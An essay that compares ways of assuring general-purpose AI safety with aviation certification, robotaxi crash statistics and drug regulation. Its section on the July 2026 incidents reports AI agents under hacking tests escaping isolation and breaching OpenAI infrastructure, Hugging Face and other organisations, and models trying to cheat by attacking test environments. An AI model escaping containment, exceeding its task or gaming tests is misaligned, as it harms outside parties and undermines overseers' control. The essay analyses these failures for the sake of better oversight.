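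Nobody can yet support such a number for a general-purpose AI. The available evidence is mostly records of what the developer did, analyses of how harm could happen, and tests of what the model can do.

### Checking the developer's process

Process assurance shows that a company took the steps that a law, code or standard requires. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, analyse the risks, decide what level of risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

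Management standards cover the whole organisation. To be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company must show an auditor that it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and corrects problems. The certificate covers the company's management, not its products, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, draws on ISO 42001, similar guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and the EU and Californian rules.

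If a developer promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons and to have a committee review the results, an auditor can confirm that the test took place and read the committee's minutes. But the paperwork will look the same whether the test was good or so easy that even a dangerous model would pass.

Checking whether people followed certain steps works well when those steps have been shown to prevent harm. Hospitals can audit how often staff wash their hands because handwashing lowers infection rates. For AI, we rarely know how much harm any particular step prevents, so a perfect record of compliance is hard to interpret.

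Outside audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, make it harder for a company to exaggerate what it did, but how much they prove depends on what the auditors can see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside groups access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Two of the groups are METR and Transluce. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These assessors could discover that OpenAI chose the wrong test, which an auditor with a checklist would probably miss.

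### Tracing how harm could happen

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and identifies how the system could cause it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many disasters happen when components that each work as intended interact in ways nobody expected. Analysts use System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for these interactions.

An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some situation, and finally asks why each might happen.

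An agent might pay a small company's suppliers by taking instructions from the owner and sending payment orders to the bank, which confirms each payment. The loss to prevent is money going to the wrong person. STPA looks for four ways a control action, such as a payment order, can be unsafe. An analyst can look for the same four in an assistant's answer to someone who asks how to stop taking a medicine.

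| How the action is unsafe | Agent paying suppliers | Assistant asked about stopping a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Doesn't pay a bill, so deliveries stop | Doesn't suggest asking a doctor |
| Harmful when given | Pays a fraudster who has sent false bank details | Gives a schedule for a drug that is dangerous to stop |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Pays before anyone has checked the delivery | Gives the schedule before asking about the person's health |
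| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Keeps paying after the contract has ended | Warns the person once, then drops the warning |

A fraudster sends a message saying that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the supplier's record. When the next invoice comes, the agent finds that its bank details match the record. The owner sees the supplier's name on the approval screen and clicks "yes", the agent pays, and the bank confirms that the money has arrived.

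Each part worked as intended, but the agent checked the invoice against a record that the fraudster had changed. The company can fix this by stopping the agent from editing bank details and having a person phone the supplier whenever those details change. We can be confident that this blocks this route to fraud without knowing how often fraudsters would have used it.

The analysis doesn't show how likely the remaining routes are or whether the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest limiting the damage from unknown routes by surrounding the AI with simpler parts that engineers can check fully. For example, the bank could refuse any payment above $5,000 or to an account less than a week old, however badly the agent behaved.

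Such limits are harder to place around an assistant. Its only control action is to give an answer, and the user decides what to do next. The third column of the table could be filled in because it covers a single question. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work in which STPA revealed overlooked hazards in a system for monitoring prescriptions and in police use of face recognition, but each of those systems had a stated purpose. An analyst would have to repeat the analysis for every use of a general-purpose assistant, including uses nobody has thought of.

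### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Capability assurance is based on what a model could do if somebody tried to misuse it or if it acted against its instructions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise that risk during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough.

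A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this definition, and on September 1 it decided that Astra did.

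OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

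A single working attack in a capability test proves that the model can produce one, but failure is much weaker evidence. A model that failed all 20 tasks in a test could still succeed on up to 14% of similar tasks (with 95% confidence), and criminals might get better results with more time or better tools. Developers therefore often apply safeguards once they can't rule out a capability.

Astra's rating doesn't show how often people will use the model to cause harm, which depends largely on the safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can retry, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors high-risk accounts and initially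 limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI gave no estimate of the combined effect of these safeguards, and its conclusion that they were sufficient is a judgement.

The safeguards can also mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

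Biological thresholds are harder to test, since no responsible evaluator would build a biological weapon to see whether a model's instructions work. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which began that summer, found no clear advantage for novices using leading models. The trial was too small to exclude a large effect, so its result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

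Companies also set their thresholds differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three developers' approaches to cyber thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It postponed setting one, then dropped the category from its framework in February 2026.

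Companies would need a common way to measure their models before they could apply the same limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

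### Rebuilding a rate from its parts

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which somebody has to estimate. Risk modelling tries to do this by breaking the harm into parts:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

extra harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose criminals break into small companies' computers and demand a ransom. All the numbers in this example are invented.

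| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $45 million |

The extra harm is $25 million a year, but the analyst is unsure about every input. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The change to harm per success applies both with and without AI.

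| Uncertain input | Plausible range | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with AI | 2.5% to 3.5% | $17.5 million to $32.5 million |
| Harm per success | $80,000 to $120,000 | $20 million to $30 million |
| Attempts with AI | 12,000 to 200,000 | $16 million to $580 million |

The number of attempts affects the estimate of extra harm most. Its range is wide because it depends on how many criminals start using the AI and how many attacks each launches, and testing the model can't reveal either. Better capability tests would narrow only the range for the chance of success. Even if evaluators knew that chance exactly, the extra harm could still be anywhere between $16 million and $580 million.

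An attacker must often get through several stages, so the chance of success is also a product of the chances of passing each one. If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, 3.1% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each chance to 60%, 7.8% succeed, 2.5 times as many. Anterola and colleagues use this structure, but they ignore any correlation between stages, which could change the result considerably.

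Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that real cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an AI model added 1% to that, the extra harm would be between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so an estimate based on reported losses would be much smaller.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public service, less for restricted access and possibly more for a model that anyone can download. In the invented example, if restricting the AI to approved users cut the factor to 0.1, the extra harm would fall from $25 million to $2.5 million. They say the evidence for this factor is the weakest of all, and they describe their numbers for attack volumes, success rates and access as assumptions for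 illustration. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to set any numerical threshold.

A model like this can still help decide what to measure next. In the ransom example, a survey of how many criminals use AI would be far more useful than another hacking benchmark.

### How regulators approve a new aircraft

Aviation regulators also have to approve a design before they know its accident rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the exchange between safety engineers, Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, explains that statistics show only in retrospect that most large airliners are safe. When regulators certify a new type, they need to know whether it will be equally safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

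Flight tests can't show that a new aircraft type meets the limit mentioned earlier, one such failure in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure of this kind, which would take ten test aircraft flying day and night about 34,000 years. Strigini and Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 that test flights before certification add almost nothing to the confidence engineers already have.

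Certification therefore depends on analysis. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can make this calculation because they understand the design and have failure records for similar parts.

A hazard analysis can still be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. An analysis that covers only the machinery would miss that kind of error. Bloomfield and Rushby include the case among failures caused by unexpected interactions.

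The comparison with aviation is discouraging for AI. Engineers can't yet explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of parts with known failure rates, because the behaviour comes from training. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the necessary understanding is infeasible at present and that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks.

Aviation also gets a crash rate eventually, because airlines record flight hours and investigators examine every serious crash. Regulators then find out whether the analysis was right. If an analysis of an AI assistant is wrong, there may be no outcome data to expose the mistake. Developers also replace their models every few months, and another engineer in the same exchange argues that changing even one parameter of a neural network invalidates a safety claim based on its past operation.

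### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks in force in July 2026, so that month's incidents are a useful test of those frameworks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

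OpenAI had some warning from its capability tests. It had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, so it knew its models could carry out serious attacks. But a High rating mainly restricted release, and the duty to minimise severe risks during development began only at Critical. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before release. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

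OpenAI's monitoring process had a similar gap. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. An auditor who checked whether OpenAI monitored what it had promised to monitor could have found nothing wrong.

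A hazard analysis might have done better, but only if the analysts had treated the test itself as a dangerous system and asked how an agent could get from the test environment to the internet and what would happen if it did. This is easier to see in hindsight, but an agent escaping from a hacking test is not a far-fetched scenario.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic then found its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes the breaches at the three organisations to evaluations set up incorrectly. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold that these breaches could have crossed.

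OpenAI responded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It now monitors all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and it estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. It also built a test from the incident that gives models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the test covers a failure that OpenAI already knows about.

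By November, OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

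California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls it one of 80 known incidents, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

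California also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court agrees, companies could be held to the frameworks they publish. That might make process assurance more reliable, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

The incident shows that OpenAI relied too heavily on isolating its models, and the company says it has learned that lesson. But one serious incident doesn't show that the frameworks are useless, since we don't know how many others they prevented.

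### Frameworks for catastrophes

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that companies wrote them to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI's framework covers an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that, as does any single case of bad medical advice.

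This is a good argument for using capability tests. Nobody should wait until there have been enough AI-assisted pandemics to measure a rate before taking precautions, and a company can reasonably handle harms like wrong doses and deleted files with other methods. The argument fails only if the company uses its catastrophe framework to suggest that its products are safe in general, because a model could stay below every threshold in the framework and still give dangerous advice to thousands of people.

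The criteria also leave out some large harms, such as a slow loss of skills or jobs, which isn't immediate and may be impossible to measure in a model before release. Persuasion is difficult to connect to a catastrophe, but it could decide a close referendum. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation.

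### Whether safety needs a defined use

Many safety engineers object that "safe" has no clear meaning until somebody specifies what the system is for. A kitchen knife, for example, is acceptably safe for a cook but not as a toy. For this reason, Feakins and colleagues include the context of use in their definition of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby's simple guards can likewise block unsafe behaviour only if engineers have defined what counts as unsafe.

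A developer can partly avoid the objection by making a narrower claim, such as that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon. Capability thresholds work this way. Such a claim covers one harm across every use, so it is useful even when nobody knows what people will ask. But somebody has to name each harm in advance, and even a long list wouldn't cover harms that depend on the situation, such as when generally correct medical advice harms a particular patient.

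Another solution is to make the company that deploys the AI responsible for the safety case. A firm that sells the payment agent knows what the agent is for, which accounts it can reach and which payments the bank will refuse, so it could argue convincingly that the agent won't empty a customer's account. It could later check that argument by counting wrong payments. Nobody is in that position with ChatGPT when people can ask it whatever they like.

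It is also easier to make a safety case for a training run than for a released assistant. During training, OpenAI controls the computers, chooses the tasks and can cut off the internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It can therefore test a specific claim, such as that no agent will reach the internet during the run. After release, users choose the tasks.

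## How far driving really differs from general-purpose AI

Researchers have to make many judgements before they can calculate a crash rate for automated cars, and some of those judgements change the result a lot. Assistants may therefore be less of a special case than they appear, even though cars seem to have crashes that anyone can count, miles to divide them by, and human drivers to compare them with, all of which assistants lack.

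### The judgements behind a crash rate

Police never learn of about half of all crashes involving human drivers, or of a third of injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Drivers often keep quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums. Companies that run automated cars, by contrast, had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, until the rules changed in June 2025. One report was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

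*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo, but first the researchers had to make the crash records for Waymo and human drivers comparable. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with too little detail to judge. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" for 80, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577.

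Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 372 of the 736 crashes and drove about 50 million miles in that period. Their crash rate depends on which of the 372 we count.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The middle row is the published result, and the other two are calculated from the same counts. The top row is unfair to Waymo because human drivers don't report scrapes to the police. Doubling the human rate to allow for the unreported half would put Waymo's rate, counting all 372 crashes, about 8% below the human rate. That assumes the crashes people don't report are much like the scrapes Waymo had to report.

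The 68% figure is probably the best of these. Two earlier studies using other methods found reductions of 64% and 55%. The choice of what to count also matters less for serious crashes, because a deployed airbag or a broken leg is hard to miss. But the exact figure depends on how three people interpreted short descriptions.

The data on human drivers has problems too. Recorded human mileage in Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human crash rate appeared to rise from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found it made little difference to their conclusions. Their San Francisco benchmark also includes Oakland, where Waymo's cars didn't drive.

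Injuries are also harder to compare because a robotaxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to injure. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless cars had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

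### Whose data, and which driver

Operators write the crash descriptions themselves. The same study had a language model read them. In 46% of the crashes where another part of the report named a police agency, the model judged the crash too minor for the police because the operator had left out a relevant fact. The model also tended to adopt the operator's account of who hit whom. Records of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them.

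Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that three sources of driving data look alike but support different claims. California's disengagement reports record how often the automation stopped driving or a test driver took over. They give some information about a company's testing, but a company that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that tests on easy ones. Federal crash reports show that crashes happened, but not how many miles the cars drove. Mileage studies such as Waymo's can support a comparison with human drivers, but only in the places and conditions they cover.

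People do mix these sources up. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides incidents from a news-based database by the automated miles that companies reported to California, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. As stated in the paper, the incidents came from several places and include near misses, while the miles are only Californian. This makes the rate hard to compare with the national human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, even though the two numbers are close.

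The software driving the cars also changes while crashes are being counted. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* examined 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, which involved three versions of the software. A single crash rate for that period averages three somewhat different drivers. The study also had to estimate how many miles fell within the period, because Waymo announces its mileage at intervals. Studies of AI assistants also mix versions when a developer replaces the model halfway through.

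### What a crash average misses

Even a perfect crash rate would leave out some things that people reasonably want from a driver. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that automated cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this isn't enough. They wrote when robotaxi companies had driven only a few million miles each, but their argument still applies.

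In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite another researcher's example, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer people inside cars and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians are in more danger than before so that people in cars are safer.

Courts also judge what a driver did on a particular day. If a car runs a red light and kills someone, its good record elsewhere is no defence. Koopman and Widen note that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse one homicide. Regulators tend to work the same way. NHTSA usually demands a fix for a specific dangerous behaviour, whatever the vehicle's overall crash rate.

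In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo doing this in Austin the following month, after a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. Six vehicles passed the bus, including at least one ordinary car that followed the Waymo. Nobody crashed, so the incident did not raise Waymo's crash rate.

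CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin for illegally passing school buses. Waymo answered that none had involved a collision, that it was confident its cars did better than people, and that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Two dozen is 0.24% of 10,000, so even if both counts covered the same length of time, Waymo would have the better record only if its cars accounted for more than 0.24% of drivers' encounters with stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo didn't give that share in its statement.

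*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's recall had worked, because most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

The obvious reply to Koopman and Widen is that if automated cars halve road deaths, keeping them off the road until they never make an unacceptable mistake will kill more people than it saves. This is a strong argument against banning the cars, but a much weaker one against fixing a known defect, or against the Austin school district's request that Waymo stop operating while the district's buses were running, which Waymo refused.

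The same demands apply to assistants. A chatbot could reduce the total number of suicides and still be unacceptable if it encouraged some teenagers to kill themselves.

### AI uses that resemble driving

Some uses of general-purpose AI look much more like driving than others. Researchers have measured error rates for clinic visits and legal citations, where they had a defined task and an error they could count.

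A company can define the task itself. Suppose an online shop uses a general-purpose model only to decide on refund requests. The shop can count wrong refunds per 1,000 requests and compare that rate with its clerks' past rate. If the AI makes 12 wrong refunds per 1,000 requests and the clerks made 20, the ratio is 0.6, which we can read in the same way as Waymo's.

This amounts to giving the AI an operational design domain. Khlaaf (2023) proposed this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a few months after ChatGPT's release, arguing that general models have too many possible uses for their risks to be evaluated without one. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its domain covers what an agent is allowed to do as well as what it can do, so a robot that can move through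 a crowded hospital corridor may still have to stay out of it at certain hours.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Many differences between cars and assistants are matters of degree. Both have unreported harms, too few severe cases for reliable statistics, changing software, and operators who control the data. Better reporting would reduce all of these problems. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, and to use the injury scale that police already use. Axios reports in *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* that Waymo supports better reporting and that an industry association has proposed a national data repository, although legislation has stalled. A law could similarly require AI developers to publish how many users and conversations they have.

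General-purpose AI seems to differ in kind from driving because it has no bounded task. Waymo can add freeways and snow to its domain, and its cars will still only be driving. An assistant's uses are open-ended, and users invent new ones without telling anybody. OpenAI could declare that ChatGPT is only for homework and office work, but it would then have to recognise and refuse everything else. A car can check on a map whether it is inside its permitted area, though Waymo's cars have sometimes entered restricted areas, whereas an assistant often can't tell whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse, a novelist or someone planning an overdose.

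The lack of a single comparison population is harder to classify, because driving doesn't quite have one either. Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, and empty cars add traffic. But in Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. This ignores any crashes that the extra traffic causes among other drivers. For an assistant, changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion, because the same advice may be worse than a therapist's and better than no advice.

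A car's harms are easier to list than an assistant's because they mostly come from collisions. We also can't add up an assistant's harms, but I don't think this sets it apart from a car. In Koopman and Widen's example involving 900 lives, we can add deaths inside and outside the car, but we can't tell from the total whether the trade is acceptable.

The main remaining difference in kind is that driving has a fixed task and general-purpose AI does not. This causes much of the difficulty with baselines, because we can't say what a person would have done instead until we know what they were doing.

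### Medicines as a closer comparison

Medicines share several of these problems. Doctors prescribe one drug for several conditions, including some for which no regulator has approved it. Side effects can take years to appear and can look like ordinary illness. The right comparison may be a placebo, an older drug or surgery.

The painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, is a good example. An early trial found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Its maker, Merck, argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, which would make Vioxx look worse than it was. In a later trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo, patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year), against 0.78 on the placebo. The difference became apparent only after 18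 months, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

Drug regulators assess a drug separately for each approved use, against a comparison that suits that use, and weigh different kinds of effects by judgement instead of adding them into a single total. A cancer drug can have side effects that nobody would accept in a headache pill. Regulators also receive reports of side effects without a reliable count of the people taking the drug. They have long experience with this problem, which incident databases also have.

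Every Vioxx tablet of a given strength was the same, while an assistant writes a new answer for each person. Regulators also had to approve Vioxx for particular uses before Merck could sell it, and a doctor had to prescribe it. Drugs stay the same for decades, whereas OpenAI, at its recent pace, would release about nine new models in the 18 months it took for Vioxx's effect on the heart to show.

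Even for cars, people disagree about what the comparison with medicine implies. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* contrasts two arguments from 2025. A neurosurgeon wrote that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached that point. A writer who has published a book on automated driving replied, in effect, that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been stopped.

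The second argument seems wrong as stated, because people die in many drug trials, and the monitors check whether more die on the drug than in the comparison group. The neurosurgeon's argument is better, but nobody assigned passengers at random to Waymo or to human drivers. Neither rule can be applied to an assistant without a comparison group.

Medicine seems a better guide than driving for measuring harm from an assistant's advice and from slow effects such as dependence or lost skill, but driving is the better guide for agents because their mistakes leave a dated record.

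### Two claims in one evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone comparing deployed AI systems should first write an "evaluation contract" that states the capability being judged, the outcome measured, the exposure, the domain, the data source and the comparator. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data the company has. The table applies this to IIHS's result for Waymo and to OpenAI's result for its October 2025 update.

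| Part of the contract | "Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than people" | "The update cut ChatGPT's poor replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Driving without crashing | Replying well to people in distress |
| Outcome | Crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | Replies that fall short of OpenAI's guidelines |
| Exposure | About 50 million miles | Not published |
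| Domain | Streets other than freeways in four urban areas, 2021–2024 | ChatGPT conversations around October 2025 |
| Data source | Companies' crash reports, police records, Waymo's mileage | OpenAI's own logs |
| Comparator | Human drivers in the same urban areas | The version of GPT-5 from August 2025 |

The assistant's column is missing only the exposure, which OpenAI could supply. The bigger problem is that the claim only compares the quality of replies from two versions of one product. Most people would rather know whether ChatGPT makes suicidal people safer.

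For that claim, the outcome would have to be something like suicide attempts, which rarely appear in the logs. The comparator would be what those people would have done without ChatGPT, which we don't know. The domain would also have to include conversations that turn to suicide only partway through. The driving claim needs no such change, because a crash is already the harm that people care about.

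Both claims depend on data from the operator. Lin and colleagues point out that the organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result. They don't want to exclude operators, but recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication.

Lin and colleagues also want companies to decide before release what to record, because some of the evidence can't be recovered later. For an assistant, this could mean asking a sample of consenting users, before they start, how they are and where else they would go for help, then asking again some months later. Lin and colleagues intend the contract for any deployed AI system, but driving is their only case study, and they say further investigation is needed into how far it transfers to other fields.

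Completing the contract doesn't settle whether a system is safe enough. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make an automated car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Koopman and Widen cite research finding that the public would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. By IIHS's figures, Waymo's cars are about three times as safe as human drivers for crashes in general and five times as safe for crashes with injuries.
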